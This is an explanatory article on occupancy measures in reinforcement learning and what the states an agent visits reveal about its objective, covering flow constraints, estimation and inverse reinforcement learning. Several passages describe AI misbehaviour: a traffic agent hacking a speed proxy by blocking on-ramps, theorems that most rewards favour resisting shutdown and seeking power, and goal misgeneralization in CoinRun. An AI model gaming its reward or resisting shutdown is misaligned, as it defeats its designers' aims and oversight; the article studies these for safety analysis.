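# State-occupancy analysis: inferring what an agent optimizes from the states it visits

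## What an occupancy measure is

State-occupancy analysis is the study of an agent through the states it visits. Its basic object is the occupancy measure, which records the share of time an agent spends in each state and how often it takes each action there. The concept comes from the mathematics of planning under uncertainty. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, use it under several names, including "occupation measure" and "discounted visitation distribution".

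Occupancy measures are useful for AI safety because an agent's expected reward depends on its behavior only through its occupancy measure. An observer who does not know what an agent optimizes can therefore look for evidence of the objective in the states the agent visits. If those states shift during training, the agent may have found a flaw in its reward. Penalizing such shifts can keep a new agent close to one that people already trust. How well these methods work depends on exactly how the occupancy measure is defined.

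### Agents, policies and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves it to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The first state comes from a starting distribution d₀. For example, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trained agents in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the agent monitors the patient's glucose level and each action is a dose of insulin.

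A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. Rewards that come later count for less: a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ. The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the rewards at each step. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1.

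The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants. Designers can rarely write it down, so they train the agent on an imperfect substitute called a proxy reward. In a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the true reward was the negative of total commute time and the proxy was average vehicle speed. The agent controlled a few autonomous cars and learned to block the highway on-ramps with them. Highway traffic sped up, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the ramps stood still. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls below that of a reference policy. The reference policy is a trusted policy used for comparison, which here was ordinary human driving.

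### The definition

The state-action occupancy of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ].

The symbol 1(…) equals one when the condition inside holds and zero otherwise, so the sum counts visits, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ. Summing over actions gives the state occupancy μ(s), the discounted share of time the agent spends in s. The entries of μ are nonnegative and sum to one, so μ is a probability distribution.

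We can also read the formula without discounting. Suppose that each run has probability 1 − γ of ending after every step, and that the agent returns to a starting state when it ends. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2023), in *A Tale of Sampling and Estimation in Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the discounted occupancy μ is the long-run distribution of this restarting process, which is the share of time the agent spends in each state. At γ = 0.99, a run has a one in a hundred chance of ending after each step, so an average run lasts a hundred steps.

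Conventions differ between papers. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) leaves out the factor 1 − γ, so its occupancies count expected discounted visits and add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) takes the plain average over the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses no discount and defines occupancy as the limit of the average as runs get longer. From here on, occupancy means the normalized, discounted version above. The choice matters more than one might expect, as a small example shows.

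### A two-state example

An agent starts in state s1. It has two actions there, "stay" and "slip", and its policy picks "slip" with probability p at each step. Slipping takes it to s2, which is absorbing: nothing leads back. After t steps the agent is still in s1 with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so the occupancy of s1 is a geometric series,

μ(s1) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ (1 − p)ᵗ = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99, the occupancy of s1 is 0.910 when p = 0.001 and 0.503 when p = 0.01. A difference of 0.009 in the two policies' action probabilities at each step in s1 therefore changes the share of time they spend there by about 41 percentage points. Small differences in action probabilities add up when the agent cannot undo its actions.

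### Why return is linear in occupancy

The link between occupancy and reward takes one line of algebra. The reward at step t equals the sum, over all states and actions, of 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a), since every term but one is zero. Put this into the formula for the return, move the sum over states and actions to the outside, and what remains inside is the definition of μ:

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

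Return is therefore a linear function of occupancy, with the rewards as coefficients. If the agent in the example earns 1 in s1 and 0 in s2, its return is 0.910 under the more careful policy and 0.503 under the other, the same numbers as before.

Policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same return under every reward function of this form, including the true reward and the proxy. The difference between two policies' returns is Σ (μ(s, a) − μ′(s, a)) R(s, a), so one policy can gain or lose reward relative to another only at state-action pairs where their occupancies differ. These results assume that reward depends only on the current state and action. They don't cover a reward for doing things in a certain order unless the state records the order.

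Return is not, however, a linear function of the policy. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason for changing variables from π to μ in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*. In the slip example, the occupancy of the averaged policy differs from the average of the two policies' occupancies. Averaging the action probabilities gives p = 0.0055, for which the occupancy of s1 is 0.647, while averaging the two occupancies gives 0.706.

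### The set of possible occupancies

Not every distribution over states and actions is the occupancy of some policy. An agent cannot spend half its time in a room that it has almost no way of entering. The exact condition is a bookkeeping rule: the time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it. In the normalized form that Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, use, for every state s,

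Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the occupancy of s. The first term on the right is the share that comes from runs starting in s, and the second is the share that arrives from elsewhere, or from s itself when the agent stays put. Together with the requirement that no μ(s, a) is negative, these equations are the Bellman flow constraints, after Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming. The same kind of equation governs water in pipes or cars on a road network.

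The constraints are linear, there are finitely many of them when the states and actions are finite, and the entries of μ add up to one. The solutions therefore form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this result to Kallenberg's 1994 work. In the slip example, the polytope is a line segment. Its endpoints are the occupancy measures of the policy that always stays, which puts all its occupancy on staying in s1, and the policy that slips at once, which puts 0.01 on slipping in s1 and 0.99 on s2. Every other value of p gives a point between them.

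The ends of the segment are deterministic policies, which never randomize, and so are the corners of the polytope in general. This is easiest to show when the agent visits every state. There is one flow equation per state, and by a standard fact about linear constraints, a corner has no more nonzero entries than there are equations. Each visited state must have at least one nonzero entry, so it has exactly one, and the policy takes a single action there. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so every reward function has an optimal deterministic policy.

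Convexity also means that mixtures of occupancies are possible occupancies. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether the agent uses p = 0.001 or p = 0.01 for the whole run. The occupancy of s1 is then the average of the two, 0.706. Syed and colleagues proved that every such mixture has an ordinary policy with the same value, and they constructed that policy from the averaged occupancy. In this example, that policy has p ≈ 0.0042.

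### Recovering the policy from the occupancy

The construction is a division. Given an occupancy measure, the probability of an action in a state is the share of that state's occupancy in which the agent takes the action:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′).

With p = 0.001, the policy spends 0.00091 of its time slipping in s1 and 0.90992 of its time in s1 overall. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives 0.001, the value of p.

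Syed and colleagues proved that this works for any μ that satisfies the flow constraints. When the policy is fixed to the one the division yields, the flow constraints become a system with one equation for each unknown μ(s, a). Because γ is below one, each diagonal entry of the system's matrix is larger in absolute value than the other entries in its column combined, so the system has exactly one solution. The policy's occupancy and the original μ both solve the system, so they are equal.

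*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) restates the theorem as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, which is slightly too strong. In a state the agent never visits, the ratio is zero over zero, so the occupancy gives no information about what the policy would do there. Wu and colleagues prove the precise version, that a policy has occupancy μ if and only if it agrees with the ratio in every state with positive occupancy. In all other states, the policy may be anything.

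The exception is only a technicality for computing an optimal return, but it is serious for judging an agent. If the agent in the example has two actions in s2, one harmless and one destructive, two policies can both stay in s1 with certainty even though one would act harmlessly in s2 and the other destructively. Their occupancy measures are identical because neither policy ever reaches s2. Only a change in the starting state or the environment would reveal the difference. Even in visited states, recovering the policy does not recover the reward behind it, since many reward functions can favor the same behavior.

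### Measuring the distance between two occupancies

Comparing a trained policy with a reference policy requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Three are in common use, and each can be computed for the slip example. The trained policy, with p = 0.01, has state occupancy μ = (0.503, 0.497) over s1 and s2, and the reference policy, with p = 0.001, has state occupancy ν = (0.910, 0.090).

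Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |μ(s) − ν(s)|. It is 0.407 here, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no state in common. Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, total variation is also the largest difference in return between the two policies that any reward function of the state with values between 0 and 1 could produce.

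The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, Σ μ(s) log(μ(s)/ν(s)), with the expectation taken over the states the trained policy visits. Here it is 0.552. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies changes it to 0.386.

Chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio minus one, giving Σ μ(s) (μ(s)/ν(s) − 1). Here it is 2.02, nearly all from s2, where the trained policy spends 5.5 times as large a share of its time as the reference policy.

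The measures treat rare states differently. Suppose a trained policy spends 1 percent of its time in a state where the reference policy spends 0.01 percent. That state adds about 0.005 to the total variation and 0.046 to the KL divergence, but 0.99 to the chi-squared divergence. If the reference policy never visits the state, KL and chi-squared divergence are both infinite, while the state still adds only 0.005 to the total variation. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger than the other two when a policy visits states that the reference policy rarely visits.

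### Estimating occupancy from rollouts

In practice, the analyst has to estimate μ from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy in its environment. The obvious way to estimate μ for a state and action is to add γᵗ for each visit to that pair at step t, average the totals over the rollouts, and multiply by 1 − γ.

Rollouts are finite, so the count misses every visit after they stop. The weight beyond step T is γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, covering 95 percent of the weight takes 299 steps (*Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, 2023), and a rollout of 100 steps leaves out 37 percent. This omission biases the estimate because late states differ from early ones. With p = 0.01, rollouts of 100 steps put the occupancy of s2 at 0.199 on average, against a true value of 0.497. Dividing by the total weight the rollouts covered raises the estimate to only 0.314.

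The restarting process offers a way around this. Each run stops at random with probability 1 − γ per step, and the estimate uses only the last state and action. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) states that the future state at such a random stopping time is an exact sample from the discounted visitation distribution. The estimate is unbiased but discards most of the data. Metelli and colleagues compared it with the alternatives and found that the best method keeps the random stopping but averages over all the states along the way. This brings back a little bias, because successive states depend on one another, but the estimates vary much less. The method's error is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

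The proof of that limit uses an environment with two states, where the quantity being estimated is nonzero in only one. If the samples miss that state, no estimator can tell whether the quantity is positive or negative there. Looking for rare bad behavior with occupancy has the same problem, because a state missing from the sample contributes nothing to the estimate, however much it matters.

Counting visits doesn't work in large environments. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), while a million rollouts of a thousand steps contain only a billion visits. Ho and Ermon describe the problem for an agent that learns by copying an expert. In a finite sample, most of the expert's occupancy values will be exactly zero, so a learner that matched them exactly would have to avoid every state missing from the sample. Counting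 also makes comparisons between policies unreliable, because two batches of rollouts from the same policy may share almost no exact states. Estimates from counts would then put their total variation near 1 and their KL and chi-squared divergences at infinity, though the true distance is zero.

The remedy is to use the similarity between states. Nkhumise and colleagues estimate a transport distance directly from two sets of rollouts. This distance is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other, so two nearly identical states count as close even if no state occurs twice. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart. With either method, the result depends on a notion of similarity that someone chose or a network learned.

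### What the discount factor hides

In occupancy analysis, the discount factor determines how much later visits to a state count relative to earlier ones, although it is usually introduced as a setting of the training algorithm. The table gives the occupancy of s1 in the slip example for several discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.074 |
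| 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.503 | 0.407 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.409 |
| 0.9999 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.081 |

At γ = 0.9, nearly all the weight falls on the first few dozen steps, when neither policy is likely to have slipped, so the two policies have similar occupancies. At γ = 0.9999, their occupancies are similar again because both policies slip early in the period that carries most of the weight. Under the undiscounted long-run average, they are indistinguishable, since each policy spends all but a vanishing share of its time in s2. The occupancies differ most when 1/(1 − γ), the average length of a run, is comparable to the time to a slip, which is 1,000 steps for one policy and 100 for the other.

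An agent that behaves well for a long time and then badly is a hard case for the same reason. At γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 has a combined weight of about 0.00004. An analyst can compute occupancies with a larger γ than the one used in training. But linearity relates an occupancy measure only to the return with the same discount factor, so occupancies at γ = 0.999 do not determine the return the agent was trained on at γ = 0.99.

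### Earlier uses

The oldest use is in linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. Because the return and the flow constraints are both linear in μ, a standard solver can find an optimal occupancy measure, and the division above turns it into an optimal policy. The formulation is especially useful when the agent must also respect limits, such as a cap on its time in dangerous states, because such a cap is one more linear constraint. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) refers readers to Altman's 1999 book for the theory. The approach is still in use. In *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Li (2026) transform one decision problem into another with a linear map between their sets of possible occupancies. This can, for example, split a large problem into smaller independent ones.

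Researchers next applied the idea to imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without seeing the reward. Syed and colleagues assumed that the unknown reward was a weighted average of known functions, and found a policy at least as good as the expert's by solving a single linear program. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 such functions, this took 11 seconds, while the faster of two variants of an earlier algorithm took 1,402 seconds. But in a driving simulator with experts who were far from optimal, the earlier algorithm found better policies. Ho and Ermon then showed that inferring a reward from the expert and training on it amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, and that an algorithm can match the two measures directly.

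Hazan and colleagues used occupancy to define exploration in an environment with no reward. Their agent looks for the policy whose state occupancy has the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its time across states as evenly as the environment allows. Entropy is concave in the occupancy, so any local maximum on the polytope is also a global maximum, but it is not concave in the policy. Their algorithm therefore works on occupancies. It repeatedly rewards the states that the current mixture of policies visits too little, finds a good policy for that reward, and adds it to the mixture.

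Transport researchers arrived at similar equations by studying traffic. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people choose routes and plan their days, in which expected visits to road links obey the same conservation rules as network flows. They warn that, despite the shared mathematics, a model that reproduces where travelers go has not necessarily recovered what they want, and may fail to predict what they will do when a road closes or a toll changes.

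## What visited states reveal about an agent's objective

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Inferring an agent's objective from the states it visits requires assuming that the agent has some reward function of states and actions, that it optimizes it well, and that the analyst knows what else the agent could have done. If all three assumptions hold, the agent's reward must be one that makes the observed occupancy optimal, but a great many rewards usually meet that condition.

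### The cone of compatible rewards

Let μ be the observed occupancy measure. A reward function R is compatible with it if the agent could not have earned more by behaving differently:

Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a) ≥ Σ ν(s, a) R(s, a), for every feasible occupancy ν.

Each alternative ν puts one linear inequality on R. The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex cone, because any positive multiple of such a reward also satisfies them, and so does the sum of any two. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so it is enough to check the inequalities for deterministic policies.

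In the two-state example, suppose rewards depend only on the state and the agent immediately leaves s1 for the absorbing state s2. At γ = 0.99, its occupancy is 0.01 on s1 and 0.99 on s2. Every run starts in s1, so every other policy spends more time there. Moving a share x of the agent's time from s2 back to s1 changes the return by x(R(s1) − R(s2)). Leaving immediately is therefore optimal exactly when R(s2) ≥ R(s1), which is all we can infer about the rewards from this behavior.

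Very different objectives satisfy that inequality. The agent may receive a reward of 1 in s2 and 0 in s1, in which case it moved to reach s2. It may receive −1 in s1 and 0 in s2, in which case it moved to escape s1 and would have gone anywhere else just as readily. Both rewards may also be 0, in which case it had no reason to move.

Allowing rewards for actions widens the set further. The condition becomes 0.01 R(s1, slip) + 0.99 R(s2) ≥ R(s1, stay). It holds for an agent that earns 1 for slipping, 0 for staying and −0.01 in s2. Slipping gives this agent a return of 0.0001, compared with 0 for staying. The agent therefore spends 99 percent of its time in s2, where its reward is lowest.

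Checking every deterministic policy is impractical, since ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million of them. Ng and Russell's condition needs only 30 inequalities in that case, one for each state and each action the agent passed over. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from s onward under the observed policy π. With rewards that depend only on the state, π is optimal if and only if, for every state s and action a,

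Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

In words, the chosen action must lead to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. In the two-state example this gives V(s2) ≥ V(s1), which again reduces to R(s2) ≥ R(s1). The condition covers every state, including those the agent never reaches, so it assumes the analyst knows the whole policy. An analyst who knows only the occupancy can impose the condition only at the states the agent visited, which leaves a larger set of possible reward functions.

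### Rewards that behavior cannot separate

Some of this ambiguity also appears in utility theory. Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes no decision, so we cannot tell from behavior alone whether one agent cares twice as much as another. Adding the same constant to every reward changes every policy's return equally, unless the task ends and the agent earns nothing afterward. In that case, adding a positive constant gives the agent a reason to prolong the task.

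A less obvious transformation is potential-based shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit to work by Ng and co-authors in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step adds the discounted potential Φ of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the potential of the first state. The return therefore changes by −(1 − γ) times the average of Φ over starting states, which is the same for every policy. Adding a constant c to the reward is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

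Shaping can make two rewards look like different objectives even when the optimal behavior is the same. In the two-state example, suppose one reward gives 0.02 for each step of staying in s1 and 0 for anything else. Shaping it with Φ(s1) = −1 and Φ(s2) = 0 produces a second reward that gives 0.03 for staying, 1 for slipping and 0 in s2. The optimal agent never slips under either reward. The second reward makes slipping look like the objective because it gives more than 30 times as much for a slip as for a step of staying, but the agent can slip only once, and staying forever gives more in total.

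Each state has one free potential. The example has three rewards to infer (staying, slipping and being in s2) and two potentials, so behavior in this environment constrains only one number, the advantage of staying over slipping. If the agent is a perfect optimizer, we learn only the sign of that number.

The most serious gap for safety is that occupancy reveals little about the reward of states the agent never visits. If the agent always stays in s1, then R(s1) ≥ R(s2), but R(s2) could be lower by a little or by a million. Avoidance gives an upper bound on an unvisited state's reward but no lower bound. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the reward in unvisited states can vary almost freely, as long as going there does not become worthwhile. An agent that regards a disaster as the worst possible outcome can therefore have the same occupancy as one that finds it slightly inconvenient.

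### Choosing one reward from the cone

Ng and Russell knew that an all-zero reward is compatible with any behavior, so they proposed choosing a more informative one: the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This rule selects a reward, but the analyst supplies the preference for wide margins and small rewards.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) makes the choice of reward matter less. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, which are the state occupancy grouped by feature. The algorithm selects the weights under which the expert most clearly outperforms every policy found so far, trains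 a policy for them, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small advantage over the best policy in the collection.

A mixture of the collected policies then does nearly as well as the expert under the true weights, whatever those weights are. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the weights, which doesn't matter for copying an expert in a fixed environment because matching the feature totals is enough. With 64 features, their bound requires about 100,000 demonstrations to guarantee a normalized return within 0.1 of the expert's with 95 percent confidence, though fewer may be enough in practice.

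Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals as the expert, so matching those totals does not determine which mixture to choose. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the distribution over paths that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as random as possible. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The algorithm adjusts the reward weights until the feature totals predicted from the model's expected state visits match the observed totals.

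"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route reached 72.4 percent. The fitted reward predicts better, but a much cruder account of what drivers want comes within seven points of it, so success at predicting routes is a weak way to choose between objectives.

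### Agents that make mistakes

The premise that the agent optimizes well is fragile if it is taken to mean that the agent is perfectly optimal. The careful agent from the slip example stays in s1 on 999 steps out of 1,000, but its occupancy still lies inside the segment that joins "always stay" to "slip at once". Expected reward is linear in occupancy, so it can peak inside this segment only if it is constant along it. Perfect optimality would therefore imply that R(s1) = R(s2), and one slip in a thousand steps would be enough to remove the evidence of a preference.

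Practical methods assume a particular kind of imperfection. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage over the best one (zero for the best, negative for the rest) and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. Suppose state s1 gives reward r and state s2 gives none. At γ = 0.99, an agent that slips from s1 to s2 loses 99r in discounted future reward, so the log odds of staying are 99βr. A slip rate of 0.01 gives βr = 0.046, and a slip rate of 0.001 gives βr = 0.070. The slip rate determines only the product βr, so the second agent may get a larger reward in s1 or may choose good actions more reliably.

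If the analyst somehow knows β, the agent's mistakes become informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy then determines the reward function on states and actions up to potential shaping. The reward's scale is no longer ambiguous, because the frequency of each error shows how much value the agent loses by making it. They prove the same result for maximum causal entropy policies, which maximize reward plus a bonus for the randomness of their actions.

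These theorems hold only for agents that err in the assumed way, and Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrators rarely do. Two reasonable models of error can also imply different preferences from the same behavior. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. A model that applies Boltzmann choice at each junction gives the third route a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, while their maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. If a driver takes the third route half the time, the junction-by-junction model implies that the driver is indifferent, while the maximum-entropy model implies a preference for the third route.

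Clumsiness can also make occupancy misleading. At γ = 0.999, an agent that always tries to stay in s1 but slips 1 percent of the time spends 91 percent of its time in s2, so ranking states by occupancy gets its objective backwards. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would still infer that the agent prefers s1, because it slips far less than half the time, but would mistake the fixed error rate for a measure of how strong that preference is. If the agent instead slips every time because it has a false belief about where slipping leads, every method described so far will imply that s2 is at least as rewarding as s1.

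Inferring an agent's objective from its behavior requires some assumption about its competence, however much behavior we observe. An agent that perfectly maximizes R and one that perfectly minimizes −R act identically in every environment, so confusing them doesn't affect predictions. Prediction is harder when an agent mixes skill and error, because an analyst who attributes a habit to preference and one who attributes it to error will expect different behavior when the agent improves.

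### States visited as a means

Time spent in a state is a poor measure of its reward, even for a perfect agent. A robot that must charge for nine steps to work for one will spend about 90 percent of its time at the charger, even if it is rewarded only for work. The cone accounts for this by comparing the robot's occupancy only with others that the battery allows, which requires the analyst to have modeled the battery. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward model can represent unavailable options as unwanted, so a driver who avoids a closed road may seem to dislike it.

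Some states are useful for so many purposes that visiting them is weak evidence of which purpose the agent has. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their proof compares the sets of state occupancies that are possible after different actions. If one action's set contains a relabeled copy of another's, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

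Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it immediately, and if it goes right, it can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Two make death the best outcome, and four make one of the fruits best. An analyst who starts with all six equally likely can eliminate only two after seeing the agent go right, and two more after seeing it take the apple.

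The result does not depend on optimization. Turner and Tadepalli show that it extends to any decision procedure that can be "retargeted", which roughly means that whenever the procedure picks the smaller set of outcomes under some setting, rearranging that setting can make it pick the larger set. In the Pac-Man case, an agent that minimizes its utility also survives under four of the six assignments, and one that picks outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time. Survival is therefore weak evidence about the agent's goal and, in this case, no evidence about its competence.

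Most rewards favor resisting shutdown, but this may not be good evidence that a trained agent will resist it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting rearrangements of a reward function reveals little about which rewards real agents have. In his main example, the designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem behind the shutdown result also implies that most rewards favor entering it. Yet a sophisticated agent would probably treat being stuck there much like being switched off.

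The count depends on how finely the modeler divides up the states, so the objection to using it as a forecast is a good one, but the point about inference still holds. However one weights the candidate rewards, staying alive or gathering resources is useful under many of them, so the observer needs to see what the agent does with the options it has kept.

### Food-seeking without a reward for food

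All of this assumes that the agent optimizes a fixed reward on states and actions. Turner and Tadepalli mention Turner's argument that training need not produce a network best described that way, because rewards modify the network during training, but the resulting network may not pursue reward in new situations. Some agents also have a clear objective that no such reward expresses.

One family follows the Maximum Occupancy Principle of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. These agents maximize only the variety of their future paths:

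E[ Σₜ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)) ].

H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state, and α and β are weights (this β is unrelated to the Boltzmann β). An action gets a higher reward when the agent was less likely to choose it, so the reward depends on the policy as well as on the state and action.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put such an agent in a grid of four rooms with a food source in a corner of each. Every step used one unit of energy, food restored some, and an agent that ran out could never move again. With plenty of energy, the agent roamed through all four rooms. With five units left and food nearby, it went to the food with little or no variation in its route. A comparison agent rewarded for food spent most of its time around a single source. Someone who watched the first agent only when its energy was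 low would have concluded that it was after food, and would have seen it use more food sources than the agent that was rewarded for food.

An agent that seeks varied paths still needs food to keep those paths open, because a dead agent has only one option forever. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found the same pattern when the agent could not see from a distance whether food was available. The agent moved on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and had 30 units of energy when full. It explored when it had more than about 15 units, and its choices narrowed toward reaching food when it had less.

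Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also compared the variety-seeking agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred outcomes and informative observations. They gave this second agent only one preference, to avoid running out of energy, and set its randomness so that the two agents survived for similar lengths of time and chose actions with similar entropy. The variety-seeking agent still traveled between the food sources more often, 13.3 times per thousand steps against 3.8, and spread its time more evenly over the grid. Both agents kept themselves fed without a reward for eating, and a detailed record of their movements could distinguish them even though their survival times were similar.

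Whether inverse reinforcement learning would go wrong here depends on the analyst's assumptions. When the agent values only the variety of its actions (β = 0), its policy is exactly the maximum causal entropy policy for a reward of zero everywhere. An analyst who assumed that model, with the right weight on entropy and an accurate account of energy and death, could recover the zero reward, up to shaping. If the model instead gives a dead agent its usual five actions, all without effect, then death no longer reduces variety in the model. The zero reward then predicts aimless wandering, and the analyst has to invent a different reward to explain the agent's trips to the food.

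### Changing the environment

The most direct way to narrow the cone is to observe the same agent in a different environment. In the original environment, an optimal agent stays under both shaped rewards, one paying 0.02 for staying and the other paying 0.03 for staying and 1 for slipping. If slipping instead returns the agent to s1, and each reward still pays the same amounts for the same actions, the agent still stays under the first reward but slips at every step under the second. This happens because the second reward fixes the payment for slipping at 1, which matches the shaping formula only while slipping leads to s2. The formula depends on the state the agent enters, so in the altered environment it would pay 0.01 for slipping, less than the 0.03 for staying, and the agent would stay. A reward that follows the formula preserves optimal behavior under any transition probabilities, so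 changing them cannot reveal the shaping.

Changing the discount factor can also distinguish between rewards, because the discount factor appears in the shaping formula. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations from agents with an entropy bonus identify a reward on states and actions up to a constant, if the demonstrations come from two discount factors or from sufficiently different environments. For a finished agent, changing the environment is usually the practical option, since retraining with a new discount factor produces a different agent.

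A reward learned in one environment can fail badly in another where the transition probabilities differ. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for arriving at A and a reward of 1 for arriving at B both give the action an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent's choices cannot show which reward it is optimizing. If the probability of reaching A rises to 0.9, the action is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on the next state, behavior in the first environment puts essentially no constraint on an action's expected reward in the second wherever the transition probabilities differ. The result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which is a reason to prefer that form when it fits the task.

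The best-known demonstration with trained networks comes from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

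The cone shows why training behavior could not identify the agent's reward. Let the reward be a for touching the coin and b for reaching the end of the level. In training the two events happen together, so running to the end is optimal whenever a + b is positive. This includes (1, 0), an agent that collects coins; (0, 1), one that runs to the end; and (−1, 2), one that prefers to avoid coins but touches them to reach the end. Moving the coin away from the end separates the two events. If a competent agent then passes a coin within easy reach, its reward is not (1, 0). Distinguishing the other two requires another change, such as placing a coin directly in the agent's path with room for a short detour.

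The agent kept its abilities in the new levels but applied them to something other than the coin, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. If it had fallen into pits or wandered aimlessly, the simplest explanation would have been that its skills did not carry over to the new levels. The agent's behavior is not reward hacking, because the training reward was correct.

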